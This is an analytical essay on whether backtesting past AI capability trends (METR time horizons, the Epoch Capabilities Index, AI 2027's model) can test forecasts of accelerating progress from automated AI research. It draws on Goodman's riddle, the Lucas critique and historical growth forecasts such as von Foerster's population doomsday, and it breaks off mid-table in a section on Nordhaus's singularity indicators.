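# Can past trends in AI capability validate forecasts of a break from those trends?

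## What is being forecast, and what does it mean to test it on the past?

AI systems have improved along fairly regular curves for more than a decade. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of forecasting methods for the RAND Corporation, reports that developers have multiplied the computing power behind their largest models by four to six each year since 2010. Scores on many tests of ability have risen over the same period. To predict what AI will be able to do in three years, people often start by extending these curves. Some forecasters think this will stop working, because they expect AI systems to take over AI research and progress to then run much faster than it did under human researchers.

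I. J. Good, a contemporary of Alan Turing, wrote as early as 1964 that the first smarter-than-human machine would set off an "intelligence explosion". OpenAI has now announced that it wants a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Both examples come from *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. In the scenario that ends in an explosion, AI at first does a small part of the research and raises productivity by perhaps 20%. Better models do a larger part, and the productivity multiplier rises to 10, then 100, then 1,000, because each improvement brings the next one sooner.

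That is two claims: that AI systems will come to do most of the work of improving AI (automated AI research, from here on), and that a large speed-up will follow. One can accept the automation and doubt the speed-up. Toner and colleagues describe a "fizzle", in which AI does more and more of the research but each unit of effort yields too little to keep the loop going. They also describe a bottleneck picture, which they name after Amdahl's law in computer science. If a fifth of the work stays with humans at human speed, the whole can never go more than five times faster, however quick the other four fifths become. And there is an "expanding pie", in which progress keeps demanding new kinds of contribution that only people can make, so that it may be very rapid and still need them. (The speed-up may already have begun in a modest way: METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at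 Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put that company's pace at roughly double its earlier one, by the account of Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.)

### Three meanings of "discontinuous"

Arguments about this forecast are often about whether progress will be "discontinuous", a word people use in at least three ways. To illustrate them, we can imagine a capability index that starts at 100 and gains 10 points a year until something changes after year 4.

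| Year | Old trend continues | Jump in level | Lasting rise in growth rate | Change in cause, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 130 | 130 | 130 | 130 |
| 4 | 140 | 140 | 140 | 140 |
| 5 | 150 | 180 | 160 | 150 |
| 6 | 160 | 190 | 180 | 170 |
| 7 | 170 | 200 | 200 | 210 |
| 8 | 180 | 210 | 220 | 290 |

On a chart, the jump in level is a step. The index gains 40 points in one year, then returns to gaining 10 a year, along a line parallel to the old one. The lasting rise in growth rate is a kink, where the line has no gap but is twice as steep from year 4 on. In the last column, people produce the gains up to year 4 and AI systems produce them afterwards. The yearly gains then double (10, 20, 40, 80), so the line curves upward. In year 5 this curve is still exactly on the old trend. In year 7 the three altered series stand at 200, 200 and 210, so they would be hard to tell apart from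 their year-7 values alone.

AI Impacts, a research group that studied breaks in the history of technology, measures jumps in years of past progress, as set out in its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. If a metric stood at 600 five years ago, had been growing by 2 a year, and is now at 800, it has made 100 years' worth of progress in 5 years, a discontinuity of 95 years. The step in the table is four years' progress in one, a discontinuity of three years. (For a real case of similar size, AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* finds a jump of a little over five years in machine chess in 2007.) The kink's 20 points in year 5 are two years' progress in one, a discontinuity of one year, far below the ten years at which AI Impacts starts to report one. The kink therefore measures smaller than the step when it arrives, although a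 doubling of the growth rate that lasts for decades matters far more than a three-year jump. AI Impacts' researchers generally recognise a faster growth mode only at the third data point.

A change in the causes of a trend need not give the trend any particular shape. The doubling gains in the table are one assumption among many. AI labour could replace human labour while the index kept rising by 10 a year, if the remaining problems got harder at the same time. Sarma and colleagues note that more automation may be needed just to keep up the current pace. The growth rate could also double with no change in who does the research, for example because companies spent more on computing power. A change in the causes that drive a trend is usually called a regime change, and statistical relationships fitted to data from before it may fail afterwards.

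The automation forecast is that the cause of growth will change and the growth rate will rise as a result. In the feedback version, the rate keeps rising. Neither version requires a sudden jump. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who expects AI that could produce 50% economic growth to come before AI that could produce 100%, probably with years in between. That progress would be continuous but far outside historical experience. So a finding that technologies rarely leap ahead of trend is weaker evidence against the forecast than it might appear, since a smooth curve can still become very steep.

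### Two measures of capability

Two real measures stand in for the imaginary index in most of this debate. One is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that an AI completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates what AI models can do, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Speeding up one Python program with a graphics processor takes a specialist about eight hours, so it counts as an eight-hour task even if a model finishes it in minutes. A 50% horizon of eight hours therefore means that the model has an even chance of completing tasks of that length in METR's collection, not that it can do a day's work in any job. The measured trend also depends on the collection. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used a new set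 of tasks and gave a doubling time since 2023 of 131 days, compared with 165 days on the old set for a largely overlapping group of models. By November, METR's staff were warning that capabilities had become harder to measure. The warning appears in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

The other measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, from the research organisation Epoch AI. A single benchmark (a fixed set of test problems) stops being informative once models get nearly everything right. The ECI gets round this by combining 41 benchmarks into one scale, which works because many models have taken several of the same tests. Each model gets a capability $C$, and each benchmark a difficulty $D$ and a slope $\alpha$, and the statistical fit looks for the values that best reproduce the scores through

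$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha (C - D)}}$$

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how fast the score changes with capability around that point. Epoch AI gives the example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. A model that moves from 140 to 150 on the ECI should go from 39% to 59% on the benchmark with the shallower slope and from 25% to 72% on the one with the steeper slope. The scale is a convention that sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The calculation uses neither release dates nor computing power, which helps anyone who wants to plot the index against either.

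Both scales involve a choice about what counts as steady progress. A horizon that goes from 1 hour to 2, 4 and 8 gains more hours each year, but researchers call the trend constant because the doublings come at even intervals. One ECI point always adds the same amount to the log-odds of a given benchmark's expected score, but nobody knows whether that is the right unit of capability. Acceleration here therefore means faster than steady progress on the chosen scale, which is a shorter doubling time for the horizon or more points a year for the ECI.

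### Trends, models and judgement

The simplest kind of forecast extrapolates a trend. It requires a measure and a curve, but no explanation of the curve's shape. For example, the 50% time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, so a forecaster can assume it will keep doubling at that rate and calculate when it will reach a week or a month. The method is transparent and has worked reasonably well elsewhere, as with Moore's law. But it "assumes continuity", as Sarma and colleagues put it, so it cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau.

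A causal model is an attempt to represent what produces progress and to work out what happens when the inputs change. Tom Davidson's 2023 model, as summarized by Sarma and colleagues, has terms for how readily AI can substitute for human researchers, how fast hardware gets cheaper and how fast training gets more efficient. The *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to the widely read 2025 scenario AI 2027, instead lists a series of capability milestones and estimates how long people alone would need to get from each one to the next. It then estimates how much the AI available at each milestone would speed up the work, and simulates progress with the speed-up growing between milestones. If AI quadrupled the pace throughout, a gap that would take human researchers four years would take one.

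Forecasts can also come from people's judgement. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median answer gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047. A similar survey a year earlier had produced 2060. When the 2023 survey asked about "full automation of labor" instead, the median was 2116, even though the two events sound nearly the same. Prediction platforms such as Metaculus pool many such judgements and update them continuously. Individual experts also publish their own forecasts. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* raises the probability of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a bit below 30%, and calls these guesses "pretty reflectively unstable".

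Of the three kinds of forecast, only a model of causes can derive a break in the trend. An extrapolated trend cannot include a break, and a judgement can include one without showing how it was reached. In practice, forecasts mix these kinds. The equations in the AI 2027 supplement are a model of causes, but the durations and speed-ups that go into them are people's estimates, which matters when testing the result.

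### Backtests, out-of-sample tests and track records

A backtest runs a forecasting method on data up to some past date and compares its output with what followed. The term comes from finance. *Backtesting with LLMs*, by FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, gives the example of testing the theory that a company is undervalued when its market price is below ten times last year's earnings. The tester uses old records to find every company that met the condition at each date, then calculates what an investor who bought them would have earned. Rules that pass such a test often lose money afterward. Their creators may have fitted them to accidents of the old data or misjudged the risk, or other traders may have noticed the pattern and traded on it until it disappeared.

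An out-of-sample test compares a fitted model's predictions with data not used to fit it. A backtest is one kind, in which the held-back data come from a later period. The held-back data can also come from larger AI models or different benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* fits several curves to past capability data, including a straight line and a hyperbola, and tests which best predicts data points left out of the fit.

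Nobody can backtest a person's judgement. A trader cannot say what she would have done in early 2016, before the Brexit vote, because she cannot set aside her knowledge of the result. FutureSearch remarks that Warren Buffett has never been backtested, though trading strategies modelled on his philosophy have. Human judgement can therefore be scored only on forecasts that people made before the outcome was known, and those scores make up a track record. For example, Ajeya Cotra published predictions about AI in 2026 on January 14 of that year. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), some ten months before the predictions were due, she judged the ones on software engineering much too conservative. A track record grows only as outcomes become known, and there cannot be one yet for the arrival of automated AI research.

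Language models are a middle case. Their training data stop at a known date, so researchers can ask a model whose data end in mid-2025 to forecast an election in November 2025. The model must not look up the answer, and even a search restricted to older pages can leak it, because sites update old articles. FutureSearch avoids this by saving 10,000 to 20,000 web pages per question in advance and letting the model search only those. This method works for events from the past few months. Testing on events a year or more in the past would require an older, weaker model.

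Backtests of formulas have the same problem. A researcher can fit a formula using only data up to 2022, but the researcher who chose that formula in 2026 had seen the whole curve, and presumably tried a few shapes before settling on one that looked right. When the inputs are expert estimates, as in the AI 2027 supplement, the experts also know the past. Such a backtest still has some value, because many formulas fail even with hindsight, but it is a weaker test than checking a forecast that someone recorded in advance and did not revise.

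Even a clean backtest measures only how well a method works while people do the research, and the forecast in dispute is that people will stop doing most of it. In the table, a straight line fitted to the years up to 3 predicts 140 for year 4, which is exactly right in all four columns because they do not differ until year 5. We therefore need to ask whether success under the old conditions gives any reason to trust a method under the new ones, and what the two periods would have to share for it to do so. New data may not settle the matter in advance either. Toner and colleagues report that, at the 2025 workshop, participants who expected fast progress and those who expected a plateau both had assumptions under which any contrary evidence would turn out to be temporary.

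## Why can two forecasts agree on all past data and part in the future?

Suppose one forecaster thinks AI progress will continue at its historical rate (a constant-trend model), and another thinks better AI will speed up AI research, so that the rate of progress rises with capability (a feedback model). To see which of them the past favours, we can ask how probable the past data are under each model. Dividing one probability by the other gives the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' theorem tells each forecaster what to do with it:

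$$\underbrace{\frac{P(\text{feedback} \mid \text{data})}{P(\text{constant} \mid \text{data})}}_{\text{odds afterwards}} = \underbrace{\frac{P(\text{data} \mid \text{feedback})}{P(\text{data} \mid \text{constant})}}_{\text{likelihood ratio}} \times \underbrace{\frac{P(\text{feedback})}{P(\text{constant})}}_{\text{prior odds}}$$

If both models make the past data equally probable, the ratio of those probabilities is 1 and the prior odds don't change. Someone who gave feedback a 20% chance before looking at the data should still give it 20% afterwards, no matter how much data there is or how well both models fit it. Either model would do very well in a backtest, but the result wouldn't help in choosing between them.

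### A worked example

Let $A$ be capability on some scale, starting at 0. In the constant-trend model it grows by 1 unit a year. In the feedback model,

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = 1 + e^{A-8}$$

where the 1 is the contribution of human researchers and the exponential term is the contribution of AI. The AI term starts at 0.0003 and equals the human one when $A$ reaches 8. The substitution $U = e^{-A}$ turns this into the linear equation $dU/dt = -U - e^{-8}$, which has the solution

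$$A(t) = -\ln\left[(1+e^{-8})\,e^{-t} - e^{-8}\right]$$

The table compares the two models and a second feedback model in which 10 replaces 8. The last column gives the median likelihood ratio in favour of the first feedback model over the constant trend, if that feedback model is true. It assumes one reading of $A$ a year, with a measurement error that has a standard deviation of 0.2.

| Year | Constant trend | Feedback, threshold 8 | Feedback, threshold 10 | Typical likelihood ratio, threshold 8 against constant |
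|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.00 | 3.01 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 4.02 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 5.00 | 5.05 | 5.01 | 1.04 |
| 6 | 6.00 | 6.15 | 6.02 | 1.35 |
| 7 | 7.00 | 7.46 | 7.05 | 19 |
| 8 | 8.00 | 16.00 | 8.15 | more than $10^{300}$ |

The first feedback model reaches infinity about three hours after the end of year 8. No real quantity does that, so the equation must fail before then, but it describes the first five years of data as well as a straight line does. The ratio in the last column is $\exp\left(\sum d^2 / 2\sigma^2\right)$, where $d$ is the gap between the models in each year and $\sigma$ is the measurement error. If feedback is true, a forecaster who initially gives it a 20% probability would typically raise that to 21% after five years, 25% after six and 82% after seven. Because of measurement error, there is still a 45% chance after five years, and about a one in nine chance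 after seven, that the readings fit the constant trend better.

The early data also can't be used to date the break. With a threshold of 10, the curve goes through the same stages two years later, so its year 7 looks like year 5 of the other curve. After five years, the typical likelihood ratio between the two feedback models is 1.03. Because the gap between feedback and the constant trend grows by a factor of about $e$ each year, making the readings ten times more precise reveals the gap only about 2.2 years sooner.

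### The same difficulty with real data

METR's time horizon data has this problem. In June 2025 the pseudonymous physicist titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, fitted two accelerating curves to METR's 80% horizons. Each had three adjustable parameters, and they fit the data almost equally well. By 2030, one curve reaches an infinite horizon, while the other reaches a horizon of a few months. By also giving plausible reasons to ignore some data points, titotal fitted six curves to the same series. Their predicted dates for AI that outperforms human programmers ranged from less than a year away to never.

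The curve that becomes infinite is the kind the AI 2027 forecasters used, in which each doubling of the horizon takes a fixed fraction less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes $T$ months and each later one takes $d$ times as long as its predecessor, infinitely many doublings take $T/(1-d)$ months in total. The forecasters started from 4.5 months and set $d$ at 0.9, so the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, before their model adds any speed-up from AI doing research. With $d$ at 0.95, it takes 90 months. Yet the two versions are less than three weeks apart after three doublings, when the horizon has grown eightfold, so a dozen noisy data points can't show whether $d$ is 0.9 or 0.95.

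On a third reading of the series, progress is slowing down. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's data and found that its steepest point had already passed. They presented this to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not as a forecast of their own. This reading has held up less well than the others, since METR's staff still described capabilities as "improving rapidly" that November. If the curve has already passed its steepest point, progress should slow over the next few months, so new data can quickly contradict this reading, while a predicted break at some unknown later date is much harder to contradict.

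In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, the AI 2027 forecasters agreed that many different lines fit the past data. They put little weight on the recent speed-up in METR's data as evidence for their accelerating curve, and said they relied more on conceptual arguments. One is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would by definition have an infinite horizon, so a trend that reaches an infinite horizon in finite time must at some point grow faster than an exponential. Whether or not that is right, it is an argument about the prior odds, and the disagreement must be about those odds if the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

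### Goodman's riddle

The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the general form of the problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). An object is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a certain date, say 2030, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The same observations therefore support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, although the second implies that emeralds first examined after 2030 will be blue.

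Goodman argued that the date in the definition of "grue" does not make it a rigged word, because whether a definition needs a date depends on which words we start with. If we start with "grue" and "bleen" (blue if examined before 2030, otherwise green), then "green" needs a date in its definition: grue if examined before 2030, otherwise bleen. So we cannot tell from the form of the words which pattern to project. Goodman thought that we rightly prefer "entrenched" words, meaning those with a long history of use in predictions.

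Which of the two models looks more natural depends on the scale used to measure capability. On the scale $A$, the constant trend is a straight line and the feedback model looks contrived, with its arbitrary 8. But suppose we measured $U = e^{-A}$ instead, perhaps as the share of some set of problems that AI cannot yet solve. Under the constant trend, $U$ shrinks at a rate proportional to its size and never reaches zero. Under feedback, it shrinks in the same way but loses a further 0.0003 a year, so it reaches zero just after year 8. On this scale neither model looks contrived, and if anything the constant trend is the odder one, because it implies that AI will never solve the last of the problems. Capability scales such as the time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index are partly conventions, so a straight line on one of them is a weaker reason to extend the trend than it seems.

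The comparison with grue is unfair to the feedback model in one respect. Researchers produce AI progress, so there is a reason to expect it to change when AI does the research, whereas nobody has a reason to expect emeralds to change colour in 2030. Entrenchment doesn't obviously favour the straight line either, because people have long made successful predictions about things that grow faster the larger they get, such as populations and nuclear chain reactions. Still, Goodman's riddle shows that the reason for preferring one continuation has to come from outside the series.

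### The Lucas critique

Economists faced a practical version of this problem in the 1970s. Their large statistical models of the economy forecast the next few quarters well, and they used the same models to predict the effects of changes in government policy. In 1976 Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* that accurate short-term forecasts were no evidence that the models could predict those effects. The equations summarise how people and firms behave, which depends partly on what they expect the government to do. A new policy changes those expectations, which changes the behaviour and therefore the equations that describe it.

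His best-known case is the Phillips curve, the observed tendency for unemployment to be low when inflation is high. Many economists read it as a menu from which a government could choose permanently lower unemployment at the price of permanently higher inflation. In Lucas's model, a producer sees the price of its own goods at once but learns the general price level only later. When all prices rise unexpectedly, each producer takes part of the rise for higher demand for its own product and makes more. Output is then

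$$y = y_{\text{normal}} + k\,(\text{actual inflation} - \text{expected inflation})$$

Suppose that $k$ is 0.5 and inflation has averaged 2% for decades, so everyone expects 2%. In years when inflation happens to be 4%, output is 1% above normal. An economist with thirty years of such data will find a stable relation and can confirm it on data held back from the fit. If the government now announces that inflation will be 4% permanently, people come to expect 4%. Actual inflation then no longer exceeds expected inflation, and the extra output disappears. No test on the old data could have revealed this, because expected inflation stayed at 2% throughout. Lucas called policy comparisons based on such models "invalid regardless of the performance of these models over the sample period".

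The errors can be large. Economists had estimated a tax credit's effect on investment by assuming that firms expected the credit to be permanent. Lucas calculated that if firms instead expected it to come and go (off for five years on average, then on for one), the effect might be around 4.5 times as large, because firms would hurry to invest while the credit lasted.

He also explained how a model with the wrong structure can still forecast well. When predictions came out too high several times in a row, professional forecasters lowered the constant in the equation by the average error. This keeps short-term forecasts close to the truth while the underlying relations drift, but uncertainty about the long run can still be unlimited. Someone who re-estimates AI's doubling time after each new release is doing much the same thing. They could be right about next year's models many times in a row,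 and that record would still be little evidence of what happens once AI does the research.

Keynesian economists did not accept that Lucas's critique mattered much in practice. According to Francesco Sergi, they replied that the parameters of their models had stayed stable through the 1970s, and that supply shocks explained that decade's combination of inflation and unemployment more simply. A good fit to past data still doesn't show that a model will hold in the future, but their reply does limit what one can conclude from Lucas's argument. A change of regime may alter the old relations a great deal or hardly at all, and Lucas's argument doesn't establish which. Someone who cites Lucas against extrapolating an AI trend has shown that the trend could fail, but needs a further reason to predict that it will.

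The mechanism is also different. In Lucas's cases people change their behaviour because they expect something new, whereas in the AI case a new kind of worker takes over the job. His proposed remedy still applies, which is to model how the parameters depend on the regime. For inflation that means estimating how producers respond as the policy rule varies, and for AI it would mean estimating how research output varies with the share of the work that AI does. Past data can help with that only if the share has varied enough to have a measurable effect.

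### Breaks as a property of the model

A later paper on economic forecasting, *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts* (Clements and Hendry, 2010), argues that whether a structural break occurs depends as much on the forecaster's model as on the world. Suppose a quantity fluctuates around one average until some date and around a higher one afterwards. A model with a single fixed average breaks down at that date, but a model with an additional term, zero before the date and one after it, has the same parameters throughout and so has no break. Likewise, in the worked example, the constant trend breaks around year 7, but the feedback equation is the same in year 1 and year 8, so its supporters would deny that a break occurred.

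The additional term is zero in all data from before the break, so any value of its coefficient fits those data equally well. Clements and Hendry generally assume that the forecaster doesn't know what process determines the break, and they trace systematic forecast failure mainly to unexpected shifts of this kind in averages or trends. Many other faults do much less harm. For example, a model that uses too few past values can still give forecasts that are right on average. So a good run of forecasts before a break is weak evidence that the model has even the present causes right.

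Their practical advice is to use methods that recover quickly after a shift. One such method predicts that the next change will equal the last one. It works well when a series moves to a new level and stays there, but much less well when each change makes the next one larger. In the worked example, a forecaster using it at the end of year 7 would add that year's gain of 1.31 to 7.46 and predict 8.77 for year 8, while the feedback model gives 16.

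### What a backtest can still do

None of this helps the constant trend. It is tempting to say that the trend has held for ten years and that anyone who predicts a break therefore bears the burden of proof. But if feedback with a late threshold implies the same ten years, they are no evidence against it, and the constant-trend model is just as untested beyond the data as its rival. There may be good grounds for expecting trends to persist, such as a record of other trends that did. Those grounds belong in the prior odds, and ten more points on the same curve would add nothing to them. (Naomi Oreskes and co-authors made a related point about models in the earth sciences, where several can fit the same observations equally well.)

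A backtest can, however, count against a model that predicts a break too early. If the constant trend is true in the worked example, seven years of readings will typically favour it over a threshold of 8 by 19 to 1. But a supporter of feedback can then propose a threshold of 10 instead. If they stated their beliefs in advance, the readings should still lower their probability of feedback, but the drop may be small. Suppose a forecaster gives feedback a 50% chance and spreads it evenly over ten thresholds, from 8 to 17. If seven readings then fall exactly on the straight line, the threshold of 8 is nearly ruled out, the odds of 9 against the constant trend fall by about a quarter, and the odds of the others barely change. The forecaster's probability of feedback falls from 50% to about 47%.

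Backtests can also find mistakes in a model's parts. The AI 2027 forecasters' code included a multiplier for how much AI was speeding up research, set at about 1.1 for early 2025. When titotal ran the code backwards to 2022, the multiplier came out at about 0.6, which would mean that AI in 2022 made researchers slower than they would have been without it. The forecasters traced this to a bug. They had meant to interpolate the gain from AI (the multiplier minus 1) between its present value and its value for a superhuman coder, but the code interpolated the multiplier itself. Halfway to that point, the code gave a multiplier of 3.06 instead of the intended 1.87. Fixing the bug made their median date for a superhuman coder nine months later. They also rejected a steeper version of their curve, in which each doubling takes 30% less time than the last, partly because it "backcasts poorly".

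The forecasters warn against relying too heavily on such checks, because METR's series is noisy and combines three benchmarks with different properties. After the repair, their accelerating curve matched past data much better, which they attribute largely to luck because they had not tested it against past data before publishing. The check also covered only the part of the model that concerns the past. One forecaster's median estimate was that a superhuman coder would multiply the pace of research by 8.5, and running the code back to 2022 cannot test that estimate.

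Measuring the parts of a feedback model separately can still provide evidence sooner. In year 5 of the worked example, AI adds 0.052 units a year to progress if the threshold is 8, and 0.007 if it is 10. That difference is too small to detect given the error in total capability. A study that measured AI's contribution to research directly, with an error of 0.01, would detect it easily, two years before the difference became clear in the total curve. Attempts to estimate the parts one at a time are attractive for this reason. Forecasts would still require extrapolation, though, because a contribution that has grown from 2% of the human one to 5% in a year may keep growing at that rate or level off at 20%.

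## What became of earlier forecasts of a break in a long trend?

In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published a forecast in *Science* that the human population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. That date has passed, so we know the outcome. The forecast closely resembles the feedback models in the last section because it assumes that the population's growth rate rises as the population grows.

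### The population doomsday

In most species crowding slows growth, since animals compete for food and attract predators. Von Foerster and his colleagues thought humans might be different. People communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might be better at keeping its members alive. They let the growth rate rise with the population $N$,

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = a\,N^{1+1/k}$$

and fitted the solution to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. With $t$ as the year, the best fit was

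$$N(t) = \frac{1.79 \times 10^{11}}{(2026.87 - t)^{0.99}}$$

The typical error was about 7%, which is very good for a formula that has three adjustable numbers and covers two thousand years. Because the exponent is close to 1, each doubling takes about half the time that remains before the final date. Each doubling is therefore about half as long as the last, whereas AI 2027 made each one only 10% shorter.

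The fit gave the date an error of five and a half years either way. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day was a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. Von Foerster and his colleagues also ran something like a backtest, calculating that Charlemagne, with the population evidence of his time, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. These figures show only that early data lead to the same date as later data, not that the date was right, which nobody could check in 1960.

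The next table compares the formula with United Nations estimates, in billions of people at the middle of each year.

| Year | Formula | Estimated population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 |
| 2025 | 131 | 8.2 |

For three decades the formula, if anything, underestimated world population. Stuart Umpleby's 1987 update in *Science* was titled *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found that population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, about halfway to doomsday. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, likewise puts the end of the formula's success in the 1990s.

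Population growth rates showed the formula failing much earlier than population totals did. *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, by the economist David Roodman (2020), reports that growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half. The formula requires a growth rate of 0.99 divided by the number of years left, or 1.5% in 1960 and 2.5% in 1987. Actual growth in 1987, the year of Umpleby's update, was below 2%. Growth had by then been too slow for the formula for about a decade, but the total still appeared to fit because it had started that decade ahead of the forecast. Checking a feedback forecast against the level of a series, and not its growth rate, can miss this kind of failure.

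The formula failed because people had fewer children as they grew richer. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) uses this change to explain why growth accelerated for most of the past 10,000 years and then stopped accelerating in the leading economies. More output used to support more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. This feedback stopped once higher incomes no longer led to larger families. Davidson argues that AI could restore it, because an economy can use extra output to build more computers even when that output no longer leads to more people.

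The 1960 forecast of an infinite human population is an awkward precedent for both sides of the AI debate. Von Foerster and his co-authors assumed that a pattern of growth two millennia old would continue, and they were wrong because the pattern broke. (They made the forecast conditional on that growth continuing, and they wanted governments to prevent it by cutting the birth rate to about half.) Someone sceptical of an intelligence explosion can point to the absurd result. But the sceptic's usual argument, that a relation which has held for a very long time will probably continue, would have supported the forecast in 1960.

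### Growth modes and world output

Later researchers who refitted the curve got different dates. Johansen and Sornette (2000), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, used population and economic data to put the singularity at 2052, give or take ten years. The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, found that the hyperbola that best fit world output went to infinity in 2004. He preferred a model in which the economy grows at a steady rate for a long time and then switches to a much faster one.

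In his 2000 revision, Hanson distinguished three such growth modes. World output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and it is approaching a doubling every 6.3 years under industry. Each mode is between 100 and 250 times faster than the one before, with the growth of animal brains as the comparison for hunting. If the next step is similar, output will double every one to two and a half weeks. Hanson thought a new mode would likely arrive within a century.

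The date of the next mode is much less certain than its speed. If each mode lasts for a similar number of doublings of world output, the next one should have arrived in 1976 or 1996, both before Hanson revised the paper. If we count only the doublings of the mode's own contribution, the dates are 2067 and 2075. Using the growth of brains as the precedent gives 2072 by one count and 2120 by the other.

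Hanson also backtested the models on data up to 1900. A plain sum of four exponentials predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, and it grew 37-fold. The model he preferred, which lets modes help or replace one another, predicted 22-fold growth. It got the eventual industrial doubling time almost exactly right but dated the transition forty years later than it did when fitted to the full data. The test was fairly easy in one respect, because industrial growth was well under way by 1900 and the model had to continue a transition already in the data rather than predict one from data up to 1700.

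The parameters of Hanson's preferred model imply that output should have grown by a factor of about 2.7 between 2000 and 2019, but by Roodman's figures it doubled. Some of the gap comes from measurement, since Hanson's data add extra growth for new and better goods. Adding it at the same rate after 2000 would raise the actual factor only to about 2.3. The acceleration towards a six-year doubling time had not appeared by 2019. This counts against his account of the industrial mode, though it is little evidence on whether a further mode will follow.

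Hanson also proposed testing the idea on the distant past. In *Testing My Growth Model*, he reasoned that if transitions resemble each other, the shift from foraging to farming should have been gradual, and he cited new archaeological finds suggesting it was. This is a real out-of-sample test of the shape of an old transition, but it doesn't show whether another is coming.

Roodman went back to the hyperbola and added randomness. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), he modelled world output since 10,000 BCE with an equation that is, roughly,

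$$\text{growth rate} = s\,Y^{B} + \delta + \text{random shocks}$$

where $Y$ is output and $\delta$ allows for steady decay or growth. His best estimate of $B$ was 0.55. Leaving the other terms aside, the growth rate therefore rises by almost half each time output doubles. Starting from 2019, the median simulated path becomes infinite in 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way, and the chance that a path never does so is about one in $10^{69}$. Roodman did not believe the infinity. He took it as a sign that the world economy is less stable than standard growth theory suggests, and showed that a version with exhaustible natural resources collapses instead of exploding.

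Roodman's model appears to fit the whole period very well, with the historical series mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated paths. But he had fitted it to all of that history, so he also ran a fairer test, refitting it for each date using only earlier data. If the model were right, the percentiles for actual output would scatter evenly between 0 and 100, with no runs of high or low values. Using data up to 1700, output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th, even though by then the fit included the start of the industrial revolution. All four percentiles since 1990 have been low.

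Its errors therefore cluster around the industrial take-off and the recent slowdown, the two changes a forecaster would most have wanted to know about. The median predicted date of the explosion also moved, from 2031 with data up to 2000 to 2047 with data up to 2019. When Roodman applied the same method to output per person, the median path exploded before 6600 BCE.

This doesn't show that growth is constant. A statistical test on Roodman's longest series, which goes back a million years, strongly rejected a constant growth rate. He points out that steady growth appears in standard economic models only when the modeler assumes it, for example by letting technology improve at a fixed rate. Much of the early data is guesswork. Roodman assumed an income of $400 a year for everyone in 10,000 BCE and filled in most incomes before 1500 from population figures. When the uncertain early values were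 raised or lowered, the median date of the explosion stayed between 2043 and 2050, so the guesswork doesn't produce the explosion, though it does contribute to the precision of the fit.

### Nordhaus's indicators

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the economist William Nordhaus (2017) asked what else should change if a break were on its way, rather than extending the trend in output itself. His model depends on how easily computers can replace workers, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. When it is below 1, labour remains a bottleneck, and cheaper computing eventually stops mattering. When it is above 1, information capital (computers, software and the like) takes a growing share of income. Because the economy can also produce more of that capital, growth speeds up without limit. In one simulation, with an elasticity of 1.25 and information capital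 improving by 10% a year, growth "goes off the charts" after about 70 years.

Nordhaus turned this into six tests and applied them to US data, most of which ended between 2012 and 2015.

| What should happen before a singularity | What he found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Close to 1, too uncertain to tell | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth rises | Slower since 1970 than before | Negative |
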